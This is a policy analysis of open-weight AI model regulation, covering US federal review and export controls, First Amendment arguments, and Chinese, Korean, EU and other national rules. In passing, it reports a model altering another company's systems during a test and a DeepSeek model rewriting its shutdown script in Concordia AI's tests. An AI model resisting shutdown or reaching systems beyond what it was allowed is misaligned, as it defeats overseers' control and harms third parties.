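Only participating companies get the details of the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* notes that they include Meta and Nvidia, both of which have released open-weight models. Officials generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of the August discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). An open developer that has not seen the rules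 cannot confirm that it is exempt or find out what would end the exemption.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director among the defendants. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nothing made public since August suggests that the exemption has changed.

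The public may also learn less from the government's tests. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### Reasons for the exemption

The administration has not published its reasons, but the exemption fits earlier federal policy. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

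The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio introduced, was more enthusiastic about open models. It presented them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a model's developer. It also argued that American open models could become global standards, and left developers to decide whether to release weights.

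In 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. The signatories' immediate concern was possible action against Chinese models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

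The best argument for the exemption is that American open models currently trail the best closed models. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, also trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Defenders have therefore usually had some time to prepare, and delaying Ergo would not have kept comparable abilities from attackers, who could download Kimi.

### The case against the exemption

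MacCarthy argues that developers should reduce their models' risks whether or not they plan to publish the weights. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake let the model onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for this plan to exempt the newer model from the same testing.

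One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or training another model on its outputs. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that hosts its model can detect such customers and cut them off. But the objection matters less for this review, which measures hacking ability. The government could test a version without safeguards to learn what criminals could do with the published weights.

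A review before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The 30-day window and early access for trusted partners could give software companies time to fix flaws before the public can download the model.

Tests after release, like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, fit NTIA's advice to monitor open models but come too late to inform the decision to publish.

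The exemption probably does little harm while American open models are well behind the frontier. It would become much harder to defend if an American company published an open model at the frontier. The government could keep the burden small by reviewing only open models that exceed a fixed threshold for cyberattack ability.

### Export controls and published weights

Export controls are federal restrictions on moving goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department administers the controls on commercial products with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an "export".

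The regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning that its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. One way to publish a file is to post it on a website that anyone can visit. The exclusion exists to protect ordinary scientific exchange, and because a licence requirement can do little about information that anyone can already obtain.

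The exclusion depends on freedom to redistribute, so weights on Hugging Face that anyone may download and share should count as published, while weights that a company sends only to approved researchers, who must not pass them on, should not. The EU defines open source differently, so a licence that forbids commercial use but lets anyone share the files could satisfy the American rule and fail the European one.

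In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

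Export-control law can still affect open models in several ways:

- Before release, weights are not yet published, so Commerce can control their transfer to foreigners.
- If a company fine-tunes an open model for a foreign customer and keeps the new weights private, the exclusion does not cover those weights.
- Americans may not support certain foreign weapons programmes or military-intelligence services, even with technology that is otherwise free of controls.
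- Commerce can restrict the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can work only at the right "chokepoints".

A harder case is an order that stops an American developer from publishing. Developers do not normally need a licence to publish, because publication takes the material outside the regulations. But in its June letter to Anthropic, Commerce relied on two broad powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Commerce could send a similar letter to a company about to release weights, arguing that posting them online would export them to every country at once.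 The company could reply that posting them would also publish them, and so end Commerce's authority.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce's claim of authority over an AI model is novel. An Anthropic customer has challenged the letter in court, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's powers. Commerce could also try to rewrite the exclusion for published material, but either approach would raise a constitutional question.

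### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein used it to challenge export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code online. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. Other appeals courts have since accepted that source code can be speech, while allowing more regulation of what the code does.

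Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

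Other contributors to Lawfare contend that language models are "pure speech", because developers build them from human expression to model it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies instead on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices, which they exercise when they select training data and design safeguards. These arguments apply more naturally to a model's answers than to a file of numbers, but banning the file would also prevent people from getting the answers.

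Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from anyone at OpenAI, but that a law on weights could still violate the First Amendment. This middle position seems the most plausible, because researchers do publish weights to share their findings, even if most people download them to use the model.

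### What a licensing rule would have to satisfy

A court's test would depend on whether it considered weights to be speech and on what the rule targeted.

| The court's view | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| Weights are speech, but the rule targets what they can do | Intermediate | An important aim unrelated to expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
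| Weights are speech, and the rule targets the ideas they express | Strict | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means |

A rule based on a model's measured hacking ability would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most, since it would apply regardless of the opinions in its output, whereas a rule against models that give politically unwelcome answers would face strict scrutiny. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence that the rule reduced a real danger, which would be difficult to show if equally capable Chinese weights were already available.

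A licensing rule also stops publication in advance, which courts call a prior restraint and view with special suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to block publication. Licensing rules also need clear criteria, so that officials cannot favour some applicants over others. Courts have required less of permit systems unrelated to content, but they still expect adequate standards and access to a judge.

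The present framework would probably fail this test if the government made it mandatory and extended it to open models. The 30-day limit would help, but developers cannot see the criteria, the NSA both sets and applies them, and the order provides no appeal. To make such a review lawful, the government could publish the general standard, keep the test questions secret and let a judge examine classified results in private. A voluntary review avoids much of the problem, unless officials use threats to stop someone from publishing protected speech.

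### Bills in Congress

The executive order does not override state laws such as California's SB 53. A bipartisan discussion draft from early June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). If it overrode state laws on frontier models without replacing their requirements, a large company that published a frontier model's weights might no longer have to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

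Another bipartisan proposal, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for high-impact models. Developers would have to explain where their training data came from and how they trained the model, which is the information that open releases most often lack. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe these requirements in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* and warn that such laws may also face First Amendment challenges because they compel companies to speak.

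The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Those regulations do not cover published weights, so the bill would not by itself stop an American company from offering Kimi K3 to foreign customers over the internet. It could still restrict those customers' access to the advanced chips the company uses to run the model.

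## Open-source provisions in other countries' AI laws and bills

Outside the EU and the United States, China's rules matter most for open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. Few other governments have written anything specific about open release. South Korea relies on a compute threshold, Canada's government planned not to regulate published models before its bill lapsed, and several countries have AI policies that do not address open release.

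### China's 2023 measures on generative AI

China has no general AI law. Its regulators issue narrow rules for particular technologies and build on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. The most important of these rules for language models is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023.

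Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. Regulators added this exclusion after consulting on a draft in April 2023.

A service provider must train on data from lawful sources, label generated images and video, and respond to illegal output by stopping it, removing it and retraining the model. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

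The measures do not mention open models, so they cover the publication of weights only if it counts as a service to the public. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, including through a programming interface. A programming interface returns content that the model has generated, whereas a download gives the user only a file. The more natural reading is therefore that a laboratory that uploads weights and runs no service has no duties under the measures, regardless of its licence or how capable its model is. A regulator could still stretch the definition to cover downloads.

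The exclusion mainly benefits universities and companies that supply only weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run public chatbots, and they have the full duties for those. A business that builds a public chatbot on another developer's weights becomes the provider, and Article 7 requires it to use a foundation model from a lawful source even though it did not train the model.

Developers may still have a commercial reason to deal with the regulator. In technical requirements issued in 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told companies to build public services only on foundation models already filed with the authorities. A national standard has since replaced that document. While such a requirement applies, a developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its weights has to consider registering even if the measures do not require it to.

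A developer outside the measures can also be sued. Under an opinion issued by China's Supreme People's Court, a provider of software-based generative AI is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous an AI system is, the higher the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. For someone who only publishes weights, a dispute about fault would probably centre on testing and warnings before release.

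### The Chinese scholars' draft laws

Chinese legal scholars have drafted complete AI laws. None of the drafts is a government bill or has legal force, but officials and companies read them as a guide to what a future law might contain.

The 2024 version of the Model AI Law, a draft from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would limit liability for open-source AI. Someone who gives away some of the modules needed for AI development as open source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, would not be liable for resulting harm. Someone who gives away a complete AI system as open source could have their liability reduced or removed, but only if they proved that they had a compliance system that met national standards and had taken suitable safety measures. A rival 2024 draft, by scholars led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law,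 also proposes relief from liability for free and open-source AI, but in less detail.

The EU exemption relieves open-source providers of specific paperwork before anyone has been harmed, whereas the Model AI Law would change who pays after an accident and reward developers for documented safety work. That is a better incentive than a waiver based on the licence alone. But its practical value is uncertain, because under the court's approach a victim already has to show fault, and a developer with good safety records would often win without any special protection for open source.

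In 2026, a third group, based at Nanjing University, proposed a short "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Such a law could easily pass without settling how to treat open models. Expert drafts were still being discussed in October, when Wagner and Lindblad covered them again in *AI Safety in China*.

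### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, TC260 published the third version of its safety framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The non-binding framework lists risks and recommends responses to them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers closed and open models together in its passage on unreliable safety mechanisms, and describes weaknesses in both. The company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, using opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. With open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The framework separately warns that attackers may tamper with a model's weights or plant backdoors in them.

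This accurately describes both problems and treats neither type of release as safe by default. Concern about open models had been growing for at least a year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already noted it in version 2.0.

The new framework also addresses people who download models. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a presenter on the television programme 新闻1+1 said the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. The guest, legal scholar Wen Yuheng, pointed out that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies, even though it is not mandatory. A Chinese business that ignored its advice on open models might therefore find it harder to persuade a regulator, or a court deciding fault, that it had been careful.

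### China's draft export controls

The most important Chinese development for open models in 2026 was a proposed change to export law. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November.

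The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The list should therefore not cover weights that anyone could download before it takes effect, such as those of Kimi K3.

New open releases are treated differently. In answers to reporters published by 凤凰网, MOFCOM explained that publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences and similar relief, so a developer could in effect file and then publish. Publishing a restricted model therefore counts as an export, but the government intends to allow it. The ministry's answers also cover other ways a Chinese company can serve foreign users.

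| How people abroad get access to a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Not an export of the model |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with automatic licensing available |
| As a new open-source release | Export, with automatic licensing |
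| As a private installation abroad, outside the company's own cloud | Export, normally needing a licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the list |

A company would need permission to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, but it could release the same weights to the whole world almost automatically. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as a measure meant only to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, while a private transfer gives one foreign company Chinese technology that nobody else has. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with the United States.

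The automatic licence probably does not cover everything on the list, because Chinese law does not allow export licences for prohibited technology. The draft would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. The ministry's answers do not make clear whether a general-purpose model that writes very good malicious code would count as prohibited technology. If it does, publishing the strongest future open models could be illegal. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox make this a practical question.

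The Chinese draft would require a developer to file before publishing weights, which US export rules normally do not. The ministry would therefore learn of the release in advance. It could later tighten the rules by granting fewer automatic licences, without changing the list.

#### Registration since October

One requirement in the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised list is in force, exporters must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology, licensing it for use abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner. Registration notifies the government and is not a request for permission.

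An open licence allows people in every country to use a model, so a first release seems to count as licensing for use abroad. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently took that view. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television reported that both had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also said that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

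The registration form suits an ordinary sale better than an upload to Hugging Face. It has fields for the technology's recipient, destination country, intended purpose and expected price. A developer that publishes weights for free doesn't know the first three and has no price to enter.

#### Why Beijing still permits open release

In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see open distribution of these models as an unacceptable risk. The article adds that China benefits because open models put its technology into products around the world, while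 American companies keep even their older models closed. The inference is reasonable for those three models, but it is little guide to how officials would treat stronger ones.

Companies have begun to set their own limits. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing it openly. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models. About a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI had published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. People who download the model get it without those filters, so approval for a hosted service is weak evidence that a model is safe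 to publish. The 2023 measures regulate the hosted service but not the open release. DeepSeek's policy requires approval for both, although the company can change it at any time.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has no exemption for open-source models. It imposes transparency duties on businesses that supply generative AI, further duties on "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and safety duties on the largest AI systems.

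The safety duties begin at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same figure as in California, New York and Illinois. Under the government's enforcement decree, they apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

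Very few open-weight models are anywhere near that amount of compute, but the Act makes no adjustment for developers that cannot monitor downloaded copies. A developer whose model is above the threshold might argue that the duties cover AI "systems" and that weights alone are not a system. The wording gives this argument some support, but a Korean court might well reject it because it would let the developer of an extremely powerful model avoid the safety duties simply by leaving out a user interface.

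The transparency duties matter more in practice. Users must be told that they are dealing with generative AI, and its output must be labeled. The ministry's guidelines place these duties on the business that deals directly with users. If a Korean company builds an image service on open weights, it has to label the images, while the laboratory that published the weights generally does not.

The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act still sets expectations for a small Korean developer that publishes weights, but it poses little legal risk.

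### Canada, Brazil and Vietnam

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems and left much of the detail to later regulations.

The text of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act did not mention open source, but the government explained its intentions in a companion document in March 2023. Researchers often publish models that others can use to build AI systems. The government reasoned that a model alone is not a fully functioning system, so distributing one as open-source software would not count as making a system "available for use" and would not trigger the duties attached to that step. Those duties would still apply to someone who released a complete high-impact system, even with open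 access.

This rule was generous to anyone who published only weights, regardless of what the model could do. The Canadian government soon moved away from it. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a political issue, the responsible minister proposed amendments with separate duties for general-purpose systems and for machine-learning models intended for high-impact uses. The original reasoning would have been much harder to apply to a bill that regulated models directly. Canada's experience is a warning about exemptions that distinguish models from systems, because the most capable general-purpose models need very little added before people can use them.

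Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024, and the bill is pending in the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate version excludes testing, research and development that do not put a system on the market, so a laboratory would be exempt until it released its weights for general use. Developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk would have extra duties even if they released their models under an open licence, as under the EU AI Act.

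Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and has no separate class for general-purpose models. It also seems to give open models no special treatment, so the legal position of someone who publishes weights depends on whether the authorities consider the release a system and, if so, how they classify its risk. This is difficult to predict for a model with thousands of possible uses.

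### Japan, the United Kingdom and India

Japan and India have no substantive binding rules on open models. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and asks businesses to cooperate with the government, but sets no penalties. India's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing law.

The United Kingdom has no general law on AI models, although the government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful ones. The closest British proposal to a rule on weights is in the Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced in February 2025, the bill made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The offence would cover a fine-tuned model shared for that purpose, with no exception for open-source releases, but not the general image model it was based on. The EU's new prohibition goes further because it can also apply to a provider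 whose safeguards are inadequate.

### What each method means for someone who only publishes weights

Suppose a laboratory uploads the weights of a capable model, charges nothing and runs no chatbot or other service.

Under an express exemption, a laboratory can find out in advance which duties it avoids, but it must meet the conditions. China's draft export list sets a simpler condition for existing models than the EU AI Act does. The technology must already be public.

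When a law sets a threshold for training compute, developers above it have the same duties whether their models are open or closed. A developer close to the threshold therefore has good reason to measure its compute carefully.

If duties depend on offering a service, as in China's 2023 measures, a laboratory that only publishes a model's weights has no duties, and the first company regulated is the one that hosts the model for the public. This approach is the easiest for publishers and the weakest for public safety, because nobody is responsible for testing a dangerous model before its weights become available.

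Under reduced liability, the laboratory can still publish the model but has a reason to test it and keep records, because it may need them in court. The strength of this incentive depends on the risk of a lawsuit. A victim would have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if the attacker ran it privately.

When a law doesn't mention open-source models, the laboratory has to work out whether general terms such as "provide", "system" or "place on the market" cover uploading a model. It also remains subject to ordinary negligence, copyright and criminal law. A large company can pay lawyers to answer these questions, but a volunteer project will usually publish without answering them.

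The table groups the instruments by their main method. Some use more than one.

| Method | China and other countries | EU and United States |
|---|---|---|
| Express exemption | China's draft export list, for technology already public; Canada's lapsed bill, as the government interpreted it in 2023 | EU AI Act, for models without systemic risk; US federal review, according to news reports |
| Threshold or risk class | South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force; Brazil's Bill 2338, pending | California's SB 53, in force; New York and Illinois, from January 2027; the EU's systemic-risk class |
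| Trigger based on offering a service | China's 2023 generative AI measures, in force | None of the main laws on models |
| Reduced liability | The Chinese scholars' drafts of 2024, with no legal force | None of the main laws on models |
| Silence | Vietnam's AI law and Japan's 2025 law, both in force | Executive Order 14409, which does not mention open models |

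## When a law reaches weights released abroad

When a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, people in Hamburg and San Francisco can download them, so the laws of several places may apply to one release. The EU AI Act reaches furthest, because it covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. American states face constitutional limits on suing foreign companies. In both the EU and the United States, it is much easier to show that a law applies to a foreign developer than to make the developer comply.

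### How a foreign model enters the EU market

A model is placed on the EU market when someone first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's examples include the first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository.

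The Commission doesn't explain when an upload to a worldwide repository counts as supply in the EU. It wants its examples read alongside the Blue Guide, its general guidance on product rules. Under that guide, the test is whether an online offer targets customers in the EU, judged by signs such as the language, the means of payment and the delivery area. A free upload to Hugging Face has no price or delivery area, so a developer could argue that it targeted nobody in particular. That argument is probably weak, since a developer that doesn't want EU users can say so in its licence.

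A model can also enter the EU market inside another company's product. Suppose a developer supplies its model only to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market too, and the original developer to be its provider, even though the developer never dealt with anyone there. The developer can avoid this only if it has excluded the model's distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its integration into products meant for the EU. In that case, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

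### An example: a Chinese laboratory and a German manufacturer

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model well below the systemic-risk threshold and uploads it to Hugging Face. A German machine-tool maker downloads the weights and builds them into software that answers customers' questions about repairs. The two companies never contact each other. Who must meet the legal duties for the model depends mainly on the licence.

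| The laboratory's licence | Provider of the model | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | The laboratory, from the day of the upload | Yes, if it also meets the other conditions |
| No commercial use without a paid licence | The laboratory, from the day of the upload | No |
| Clear ban on all use and distribution in the EU, including in products | Probably the German firm, once it supplies its product | No |

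If the laboratory releases the model under Apache 2.0, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The German firm is the provider only of its own AI system, so it has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI but has no obligations for the model.

If the laboratory has excluded the EU, the German firm's position is much worse. It would need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary for a model it did not train, and only the laboratory knows what went into the training data. It could not claim the open-source exemption, because the licence does not grant the necessary rights, and it would be using the model without permission. A well-advised firm would choose another model, so the rule's main effect is to keep excluded models out of European products.

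The Commission's text describes the exclusion for models first supplied outside the EU, but leaves open whether it also covers this example, in which the German firm downloads the weights in Germany. Treating the two cases alike makes sense, because the laboratory has refused to supply the EU in both.

### Meta's exclusion of EU users

Meta is the best-known developer to have withheld open-weight models from the EU. In July 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, it announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models there, which handle images as well as text. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, granted no rights to its multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, but did not restrict the text-only models in this way. All the Llama 4 models released in April 2025 were multimodal,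 so the exclusion covered the whole family.

The exclusion only partly kept the models out of the EU. Meta blocked EU users on its official Hugging Face pages. But its licence let everyone else redistribute the models, and other developers soon posted copies on pages without that check. A hobbyist in Madrid could therefore easily get the files but had no right to use them. Large European companies had more reason to comply, because Meta could sue them.

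Meta's wording probably does not meet the Commission's standard for excluding the EU either, because it expressly allowed people in the EU to use products that contained the models. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app in Paris, and the standard requires developers to rule out that kind of integration. On this reading, Meta is still the provider. Tencent, a Chinese company, came much closer to a clear exclusion in its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator from December 2024. That licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there.

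Either kind of term defeats the open-source exemption, because it denies people in the EU the right of access. Losing the exemption matters little to a developer whose exclusion is effective, since it is not the provider and has no provider duties. But if the exclusion is ineffective, the developer remains the provider and has lost the exemption. Meta had no exemption to lose, because the Llama licence's limit on very large companies already disqualifies it.

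### Universities and volunteer groups abroad

The Act's duties apply only when a model is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which may not cover a release by a foreign university or volunteer project. The Commission has not applied the phrase to a foreign non-profit, but it dropped academic models from its reference examples, which suggests that it is not targeting pure research releases.

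The Act probably doesn't cover a Canadian university that trains a model with public research money, publishes it once under Apache 2.0 and sells nothing connected with it. The university's case for being outside the Act is weaker if it sells hosted access, or if a company pays for the training in order to use the model in the company's own products. If the company had the model developed on its behalf and released it under its own name, the company would be the provider.

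Volunteer groups are harder to classify because they often depend on companies for computing power and staff. A cloud company's donation does not by itself turn a volunteer project into a business, but regular releases that promote the donor's paid services might. When a group counts as a provider, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as responsible, though it may treat the whole group as responsible. An informal group with members in ten countries may have no legal entity that the Commission could contact or fine.

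The guidelines don't explain what happens when a company builds a university's non-commercial model into a product for the EU. Read literally, the rule on integrated models makes the university the provider unless it has excluded the EU. The university could reply that the rule depends on "making available", which the Act defines as commercial supply, so it never applied. If that is right, the model may have no provider, which is what the Commission wanted to prevent. The university could protect itself by excluding the EU, but that would deprive European researchers of the model. It would be better for the Commission to state briefly that genuine research releases stay outside the rule.

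### No contact inside the EU

A foreign provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need a representative in the EU. For other foreign providers, the Act lets the AI Office deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. A representative must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the rules, and must tell the AI Office why. When a provider has no representative, the AI Office has to contact the provider directly and gets no such warning.

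The Commission can still fine an exempt developer in China for ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers. But it can directly enforce a fine only against assets in the EU, so a developer with no office, bank account or customers there risks little by not replying.

Developers also decide for themselves whether they are exempt. A company that wrongly believes its licence is open source may have no representative when it should have one, and the AI Office would have to find the model and read its licence to discover the mistake. The law could require exempt foreign providers to register an email address and a named contact with the AI Office. This would take a small laboratory almost no effort and would restore the most useful part of the duty to appoint a representative.

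The AI Office already seems to expect most providers to have a representative. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written by a lawyer who represents model providers, lists appointing one among the preparations that the office took for granted in its first formal requests. His firm sells this service, so he has an interest in emphasising the need for it.

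### Chinese developers and the AI Office

No Chinese model developer has publicly confirmed that it is working with the AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, where open-source providers also have duties. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Commission's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not tell Euractiv which companies they were (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*),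 but it would be surprising if none were Chinese.

The AI Office has been closely monitoring the Chinese company DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals, according to an internal document obtained by MLex (*China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*).

Chinese companies have mostly stayed out of the EU's voluntary codes. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code for general-purpose models. Meta also declined to sign it. Around 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by August 2026. Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among them and could name only one Chinese-owned company, the computer maker Lenovo.

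Not signing is lawful, but it brings extra work. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. This pressure depends on the AI Office's capacity. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

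### American states and foreign developers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, wherever the developer is based. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Either law could therefore apply to a Chinese company that released a large enough model, although no leading Chinese open model seems to exceed the compute threshold yet.

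A state would then need a court with jurisdiction over the company. Under the US Constitution, a company based elsewhere can generally be sued in a state only if it deliberately directed its activities at that state and the case relates to those activities. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's metal-cutting machine had injured a worker in New Jersey. The company sold its machines through an American distributor and wanted customers throughout the country, but the Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case because the company had not aimed its business at that state.

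An upload to Hugging Face looks similar, since it is available in every state without targeting any of them. A developer that also does business in California has a weaker defence. If Moonshot signed one of its commercial agreements for Kimi K3 with a San Francisco hosting company, for example, the contract would link it directly to the state. Courts have also become more willing to hear cases about online businesses. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a Californian to sue an online payments company over software it had placed on his phone, even though the company treated customers in every state alike. That ruling helps the state more against a company whose chatbot collects Californians' data than against a laboratory that only posts files.

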